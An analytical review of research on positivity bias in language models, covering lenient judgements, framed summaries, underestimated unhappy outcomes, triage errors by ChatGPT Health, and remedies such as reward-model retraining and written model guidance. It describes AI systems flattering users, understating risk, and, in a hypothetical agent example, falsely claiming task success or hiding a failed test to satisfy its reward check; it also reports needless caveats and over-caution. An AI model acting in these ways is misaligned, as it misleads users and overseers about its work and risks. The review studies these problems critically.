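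Developers tune all three models on preferences in some form, yet only one is lenient, so preference tuning doesn't make leniency inevitable. It may have contributed to Gemini's leniency, but neither study compares a model with an earlier stage of its own training.

### Summaries that change the source

A summary can soften bad news by changing its emphasis without stating anything false. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, checked news summaries by 27 models for framing (selective emphasis and omission). The models' summaries often contained more framing than human-written ones, and the rates were especially high for science and public health. This is a reason to check medical summaries, but it isn't evidence of softening, because a summary that exaggerates a danger also counts as framed.

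*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) also recorded the direction of framing changes in models' summaries of media interviews and Amazon reviews. Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the framing in 14.5 to 16 per cent of their summaries, and the small model Phi-3 Mini did so in 34.5 per cent. When summarising the product reviews, the models tended to play down positive sentiment, which is the opposite of what a preference for good news would predict.

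Summaries may drift towards neutral, weakening praise and complaints alike. That would explain both this result and the flat summaries that Krasitskii and colleagues got from preference-tuned models. Summarising cuts detail, and the vivid details that convey a writer's feelings may be cut first, with or without preference tuning.

### Forecasts of unhappy endings

The best-known evidence that models understate risk comes from *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024). In this study, models read the beginnings of real conversations and estimated how likely a particular ending was. The unhappy endings included personal attacks among Wikipedia editors and Reddit users, dissatisfied negotiators and refusals to give to charity. The bias in the table is the average forecast minus the share of conversations that ended that way, so a negative figure means the forecasts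 were too low on average.

| Model | Bias for unhappy outcomes | Bias for all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −11 | −1.1 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | −5.6 | −1.3 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | −10.6 | +1.8 |

GPT-4's underestimate, which the paper gives as "about 11%", is in percentage points. The same tables give Brier scores, which can't exceed 1, as numbers such as 20.7, so the researchers must have multiplied their results by 100. If 40 per cent of conversations ended in a personal attack, a bias of −11 would mean an average forecast of 29 per cent. Reducing 40 per cent by 11 per cent of itself would give 35.6 per cent, a much smaller error.

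The small bias for all outcomes suggests that the models weren't just giving low numbers to everything, but it doesn't show that their other forecasts were accurate. To study unhappy endings, Sicilia and colleagues reversed some questions, for example by asking whether both negotiators would be unhappy instead of whether both would be happy. If the figure for all outcomes uses the original questions, overestimates of happiness and underestimates of attacks would partly cancel out.

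Sicilia and colleagues proposed that preference tuning caused the bias, since annotators presumably find conflict undesirable. They did not test any base models, and one result in the table casts doubt on this explanation. Llama-2-chat 7B had been tuned for chat, as had the larger version, but it showed almost no bias against unhappy outcomes. Missing context could also explain the low forecasts. Personal attacks are rare in ordinary discussions, so a model that wasn't given their rate in the researchers' sample would tend to guess too low. Some prompts included an average rate, but others gave a deliberately wrong rate or none.

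The result also depended on how the researchers obtained the forecast. When they used the probability that Llama-2-chat 70B gave to the word "yes" instead of asking it for a number, its bias on unhappy outcomes became +3.6. The forecasts from that method were 49.4 points too low across all outcomes, so the positive figure is no more trustworthy than the negative one.

### Why *OptimismBench* can't settle the question

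*OptimismBench* covers 16 newer models and labels 14 of them optimistic, but its main score doesn't measure optimism. Each model estimates the chance that something will succeed and, in a separate prompt, the chance that it will fail. The score, called skew, is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

This equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change it, so it can't show whether a model's estimates are optimistic or pessimistic.

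| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Label under the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | +10 | Optimistic |
| 30 | 80 | +10 | Optimistic |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | Neither |

A positive skew means that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the prompt mentions, so the benchmark's "optimistic" and "pessimistic" labels are not evidence of optimism or pessimism. This applies to its labels for Gemini Flash and GPT-5.4 (optimistic) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (pessimistic), including those in other languages.

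The averages behind the scores are more useful. On average, GPT-5.4 mini put the chance of success at 57.3 per cent and the chance of failure at 55.8 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 put them at 43.4 and 48.9. Rescaling each pair to add up to 100 makes the chance of success about 51 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and 47 per cent for Claude. That is a difference of about 4 points, although the models' skews of +13.1 and −7.7 are almost 21 points apart. The scenarios are invented and have no known outcomes, so we can't tell which model is closer to the truth.

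The same problem affects the benchmark's comparison of base models with their chat versions. Post-training raised the skew in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered it in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points. This is good evidence that different companies' post-training can push probability judgements in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that either company made its models more hopeful. The comparison also covers all of post-training, not just preference tuning.

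A pilot test that seems to show caution has the same flaw. Seven models rated how strongly they would recommend taking an action and, separately, not taking it. Six had skews between −13 and −69, which the benchmark counts as cautious. But a model that gives each option 20 out of 100 has a skew of −60, and it has declined to recommend either. That may be unhelpful, but it isn't a warning. (The ratings of winning and losing money by Marks and Vollberg's models don't fill the gap, because they measure how strong a feeling would be and not how likely the event is.)

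### Medical triage

Testers can count understated and overstated risk on one scale by using triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, reports how the feature handled 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to decide whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

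In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52 per cent), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home (65 per cent), it recommended more care than they needed, usually by one level. A system that is often unsure will make both kinds of mistake, because it can only err towards too little care in the most urgent cases and too much in the least urgent. The emergency results alone therefore don't establish a tendency towards dangerous reassurance.

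Missing information explains much of the unnecessary caution. When patients who could stay at home gave only their symptoms, the advice was right 34 per cent of the time. When they also gave test results or findings from a physical examination, it was right 95 per cent of the time. For a patient with a mild sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 13 of 16 responses when it had only the symptoms, and in none when it also had normal blood results and a negative strep test.

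Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 concerned an asthma attack, where ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign in the blood results but treated the patient "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas. A general tendency to avoid alarming people should have affected those cases too, so poor judgement about how asthma gets worse is a simpler explanation.

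The borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, give better evidence of a lean towards reassurance. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent level 61 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent when the choice was between the emergency department and a doctor within 48 hours. Both choices were acceptable, so ignorance is a weaker explanation here, but the aim may have been to avoid needless hospital visits. When relatives or friends in the story played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13 per cent of borderline responses, against 3 per cent otherwise. Only 21 of all 40 changes were towards less urgent care.

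Safety messages were also inconsistent. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient gave no test results and in none when the message included normal ones, even though normal blood tests don't make such a patient safe. The banner may come from a separate safeguard, in which case its absence is weak evidence of how preference tuning affected the model.

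### A disputed standard for emergencies

The 52 per cent figure comes from four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the standard version of each to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not have access to ChatGPT Health. The share of emergencies that the models appeared to underrate depended heavily on the evaluation format.

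| Message | Required answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| The same facts in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| The same facts in a patient's words | A single letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as not urgent enough was in the category of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, these answers typically recommended checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The models that judged the answers were told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so the scores left out a warning that a patient reading the whole answer would have seen.

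The reference answers were also in doubt. A physician who checked a sample of the models' answers disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, and rated 20 of the 23 answers safe. If that physician is right, most of the failures in the original test were reasonable advice. If the original three physicians are right, the problem is real and also occurs outside free text, because the models chose the emergency department in only 2 of 12 single-letter answers about the asthma patient who gave no test results. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the experiment also can't fully separate a change in scoring from a change in advice.

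Across all 60 cases, the free-text answers overrated urgency slightly more often than they underrated it (170 judgements against 137). Smaller tests also found more caution than reassurance. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to hospital but overrated the urgency of a kidney infection. The online checker of Britain's NHS 111 service missed one of the emergencies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of several kinds of AI tool, reports that they underrated urgency in 2 to 17 per cent of assessments and overrated it in 8 to 29 per cent.

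This over-caution counts against the idea that models always lean toward good news. Preference tuning could still cause it, because raters may like answers that sound safe, and developers may reward a recommendation to see a doctor. The same tuning could therefore lead a model to overrate a business plan and overstate the danger of a sore throat.

### Prognoses, investments and finished tasks

Triage covers only how soon a patient should be seen. To test how a model explains a prognosis, a tester could give it a specialist's letter and check whether a statement such as "treatment will not cure this" appears in the explanation. The patient's rating would be a poor standard, since the cancer patients in Houston preferred the more optimistic doctor. For financial advice, known outcomes are a better standard than opinions, provided they postdate the model's training data, which may otherwise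 show which investments did well.

AI agents allow an unusually clear check because they carry out tasks, such as writing software, and then report on the result. A tester can run hidden tests on the work and compare the results with the agent's report. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks but reports success on 85, including 68 of the 70 it completed. It has made 17 false claims of success and failed to report two real successes, so it has overstated its success rate by 15 percentage points.

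The agent's log helps explain those 17 claims. If the agent saw a test fail and left this out of its report, it withheld bad news. If every test it ran had passed, it probably didn't know about the fault. Withholding bad news needn't come from raters who prefer cheerful reports, because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks could also learn to claim success if the reward depends on a check that its report can influence.

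## Reducing unwanted positivity without making the model harsh

A developer can make a model less positive at almost any stage of its development, but it is easy to remove the wrong thing. Cutting sympathy and exclamation marks would lower a model's sentiment score, but the model could still tell someone that a flawed plan for a candle shop is sound. A good remedy makes the model's verdicts and descriptions of risk more accurate while removing as little harmless kindness as possible.

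### Changing what the preference data reward

Developers can start by asking raters to mark accuracy and tone separately, instead of choosing the better answer overall. Instructions affect raters, since the people who judged story continuations for Ziegler and colleagues chose happy ones when told to. But separate marks help only if the developer gives accuracy enough weight when combining them. Suppose a cheerful, misleading answer gets 5 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for tone, while a plain, correct one gets 9 and 4. With a simple average, the misleading answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent, the correct answer scores higher, 8.0 to 5.8.

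Giving tone and accuracy separate marks doesn't remove the halo effect. A developer can reduce it by having one group judge tone and another check a bare list of the answer's claims against a source. This costs more and works only where a source exists.

Pairs with equal content and different tone offer another way to correct the data. If the developer labels such a pair as a tie, the reward model's loss for a score difference d between the warm and plain versions is

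L(d) = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

where σ is the logistic function. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − ½, so the loss is lowest when d is zero and the two versions score the same. Labelling the plain version as the winner every time has a very different effect. The loss then keeps falling as the warm version's score drops, and nothing in the pair tells the model where to stop. With beta at 0.1, a reward model that scored warm answers just 0.2 too low would cut their share from 50 to 12 per cent in a fully tuned model.

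Even labeling answers that differ only in tone as ties would teach the reward model to give no credit for considerate wording, which participants in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* valued when the verdict was unwelcome. To target misleading verdicts directly, it may be better to leave raters' preferences about wording alone and add pairs in which both answers are equally warm but only one is accurate.

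Public leaderboards can also reduce the incentive to produce cheerful models. Arena, for example, estimates how many votes tone earns and adjusts its ranking to account for them. This affects models only if developers respond to the changed incentive. A single average adjustment will also be wrong for many requests, because cheerfulness wins votes in some conversations and loses them in others. The adjustment doesn't address accuracy either, so a model that calmly approves of bad plans keeps its rank.

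### Retraining the reward model

The best-documented remedy is the counterfactual retraining in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The researchers took the preference data behind their four reward models and looked for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, and the researchers paired this version with the original winner, which remained the preferred answer. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual, then trained the reward models further on the combined data.

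Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model's choice differed from that of most human judges, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average difference between how often models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 per cent. The paper gives these reductions as 6.9 and 10.6 per cent, but they are percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

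The averages hide a result that matters more for positivity.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure (such as lists) | +4.7 |

For sycophancy, the feature closest to positivity, miscalibration rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models already chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, and the new data pushed them further in the same direction. With 100 test pairs, a rise of 3.8 points could be partly chance, but the explanation is plausible because the researchers added sycophancy only to the losing answers in the new training pairs. The new data therefore had no examples of a good answer that happened to be sycophantic.

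Doing the same with warmth could teach the reward model that kindness is a sign of a bad answer. Adding warmth to the winner in half of the new pairs and to the loser in the other half should avoid this, since warmth would then not predict which answer wins. It would also help to measure the bias first, because retraining worked well for jargon and vagueness, which the models strongly overvalued, but did harm where there was little to correct. The researchers acknowledge that RewardBench is only a coarse guide to how useful a reward model will be in practice, so the effect on a chatbot's replies still needs to be tested.

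### Rewards from checkable outcomes

Where the truth eventually comes out, a developer can drop the rater's opinion and reward accuracy itself. For a forecast p that a shop will close, the Brier score is (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the shop closes and 0 if it survives, and lower is better. If the true chance of closing is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. If 60 per cent of such shops close, a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.24 on average. A comforting forecast of 25 per cent and a gloomy one of 95 per cent both score a worse 0.36, so this reward doesn't favour excessive pessimism either.

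There is little direct evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduces positivity. Reasoning models, which usually get a lot of this training, were less positive in two of the comparisons with people, but they differ from other models in several ways, so this training may not be the reason. In the OLMo stories, the last stage of this training left the balance of warm and unpleasant sentences almost unchanged. That isn't surprising, because whether a mathematics answer is correct doesn't depend on its tone.

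Most advice also has no outcome that anyone can check. Nobody learns what would have happened if the shopkeeper had kept their job. A model trained to be accurate only on checkable forecasts may not become more accurate in its judgements about essays and relationships.

### Written guidance on candour

Developers also write down how their models should respond to people who want feedback. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to give constructive criticism of users' work, not to change its stance just to agree with them, and not to tell white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The approved reply is sympathetic but doesn't predict whether she will. OpenAI marked the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation.

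Another example concerns a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. Both the approved and the rejected replies praise the poem. The approved reply is longer and more complimentary, but it mentions that the poem doesn't follow the usual pattern of five, seven and five syllables. OpenAI objects to the rejected reply because it leaves this out, not because it praises the poem.

In the same document, OpenAI told the model to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless asked, which makes understated risk harder to detect. "It might not last the year" could mean a 20 or a 70 per cent chance of closing, so a tester has to ask for a number before comparing the reply with the evidence.

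The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the detailed guidance on style and leaves the model to adapt to what people prefer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask the model to take a side, but the model shouldn't infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear. This gives users most of the control over style while protecting the content of the answer, which is roughly the right division. The new version also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

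The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 takes a similar position. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and should not tell even the white lies that people tell to be polite. It may choose what to emphasise and frame things kindly, provided it doesn't mislead. That allowance is sensible, but it could also let Claude soften its replies too much, since a reply can emphasise the rent and omit the five-year lease without containing a false sentence.

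Guidance works only as far as training makes a model follow it. OpenAI tested its models against the text-only parts of the Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. These scores cover every kind of rule, so compliance with the rules on candour could be higher or lower. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged, when it released the 2026 version, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

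A model can also overcorrect for flattery. Horn (2026) complains in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add a caveat or a small disagreement when the right answer is simply yes. Horn wonders whether this comes from efforts to avoid sycophancy, but also suggests that training may have rewarded the habit for other reasons. This is one user's impression, and Horn considers the problem less serious than GPT-4o's flattery. But needless disagreement is still an error, and a test that measures only agreement would score it as an improvement.

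### Tone settings and the reaction to GPT-5

The last remedy lets users choose the tone, which suits Caoui's finding that they differ widely in how much positivity they like. But a warmth setting may also change the model's verdict. Claude became more sycophantic when Anthropic's researchers strengthened its "loving" vector, and an instruction to be warm could have a similar effect. A developer can check for this by asking for a verdict on the same plan under every setting. The default still matters for people who never change the setting.

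Users can react strongly to a change in a model's default behaviour, as OpenAI found in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The change came a little over three months after the company withdrew the flattering update. Among other aims, OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to be less effusive and less agreeable. In its launch announcement, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. It also introduced four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) describes these as another measure against excessive agreeability.

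Many users complained that the new model was cold. Some had grown attached to the old one, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* stresses that these included people with no delusions about AI. But it is hard to tell how much of the reaction was about tone, because OpenAI had removed its older models at the same time, which according to SQ Magazine disrupted long-time users' work. Users angry about losing a familiar tool might well have called its replacement cold.

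OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer the same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised that users would soon be able to adjust the style.

Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The objection is fair, because "Good question" is praise under the definition that Vennemeyer and colleagues use, and it is undeserved if the question is poor. A test that counts how often a model endorses false beliefs wouldn't detect any change, because the compliment endorses nothing beyond the question itself. A better check would compare how often the phrase follows good and bad questions. If the rates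 are the same, the phrase gives no information about the question's quality, which is a small fault but makes the model's praise less meaningful.

OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to paying ChatGPT users until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was retired. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two changes to the default tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, which became "more conversational" on 22 January 2026 and "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. By January, users could also adjust the model's warmth and use of emojis. The notes on these changes give no figures for sycophancy or accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's judgments changed along with its tone.

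In August, OpenAI made its model colder and less sycophantic, then restored some of the warmth. The company's own tests found that the sycophancy did not return. If those tests are sound, OpenAI could respond to users' complaints about a cold manner without giving them more favourable verdicts.

### Whether the human average is the right target

The positivity gap measures how far a model's positivity is from people's, and for some uses the right aim is a gap of zero. A model that simulates survey respondents or characters in a chat should be as angry and divided as real people, and a model that edits someone's essay should not change the essay's mood.

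The case for reducing positivity is weaker for an assistant than for a model writing essays, because an assistant replies to one person who has asked for help and may be anxious about the answer. People in comparable jobs, such as nurses and tutors, are warmer than people writing essays, and few would call their warmth a bias.

Human writing is also a poor standard for candour. Experiments on the MUM effect found that people put off giving bad news. A language model that matched the average human adviser would do the same, and could leave many people misinformed.

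However, there are reasons not to make an assistant as warm as its users like. The cancer patients in Houston trusted the more optimistic doctor more, so users may trust a pleasant model more than its judgement deserves. A human adviser's warmth also varies with the occasion, but tuning can make a model warm nearly every time, so that users can no longer infer anything from its warmth.

Some people also think kindness is more than a matter of manner. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for treating its old sections on kindness and loving humanity as style guidance that it could retire. On this view, caring about the person is a reason to tell them about the lease, and a model that learned kindness only as a tone has learned the wrong thing. This is a persuasive argument about what developers should want, but it doesn't help much with measurement, because a tester can see whether the reply mentions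 the lease but not why it does.

Accuracy is a firmer standard than any human average. If 60 per cent of similar shops close within a year, that figure is the same for anxious and confident readers, in an essay or a chat. The standard has limits, since experts disagree about an essay's quality and many risks have no reliable estimate. But where a good estimate or an expert consensus exists, a developer has little excuse for a model that consistently departs from it in one direction. Tone can then vary with the setting and the user's wishes, as long as the model meets some minimum of courtesy.

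### An acceptance test with two scores

Before releasing a less positive model, a developer could test it on 200 business plans, 100 weak and 100 strong. Experienced shopkeepers would first agree on a mark out of 10 for each plan. The test needs strong plans because a model that condemns everything would seem candid if tested only on weak ones.

Each version of the model writes a reply to the owner of every plan. One group of raters scores the replies for warmth from 1 to 7, without judging whether the advice is right. An assistant then reduces each reply to a plain list of its verdicts and stated problems, and a second group of raters estimates the plan's mark out of 10 from this list. These raters never see the original wording, so a pleasant tone can't affect their estimates. The accuracy score is the estimated mark minus the experts' mark, averaged separately for weak and strong plans.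 If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 plans give a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

The developer sets the limits in advance. In this example, which uses invented figures, human advisers average 4.8 for warmth. A new version of the model must score at least 4.5 for warmth, and both of its accuracy scores must be within 0.5 of zero.

| Version | Warmth | Error on weak plans | Error on strong plans | Result |
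|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 6.1 | +1.9 | +0.2 | Fails: too generous to weak plans |
| A | 3.2 | +1.8 | +0.1 | Fails: colder but no more candid |
| B | 5.7 | +0.3 | 0.0 | Passes |
| C | 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | Fails: overcorrected |

A sentiment score would favour version A, which is less warm than before but still makes bad judgements. Version B is warmer than the human advisers but still passes because its verdicts are right.

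Version C overcorrects. It is polite enough to pass the test for warmth and scores weak plans accurately, but it scores strong plans 1.4 points too low, which the current model didn't do. Someone with a good bakery plan, which the experts gave 7, would get a score between 5 and 6 from version C and might give up a business that would have succeeded. The comparison with the current model is needed because many models already score strong work too low, and the remedy didn't cause that error. The same layout works for risk, with the average forecast of closure minus the share of shops that closed as the accuracy score. Overcorrection would then mean forecasts that were clearly too high.
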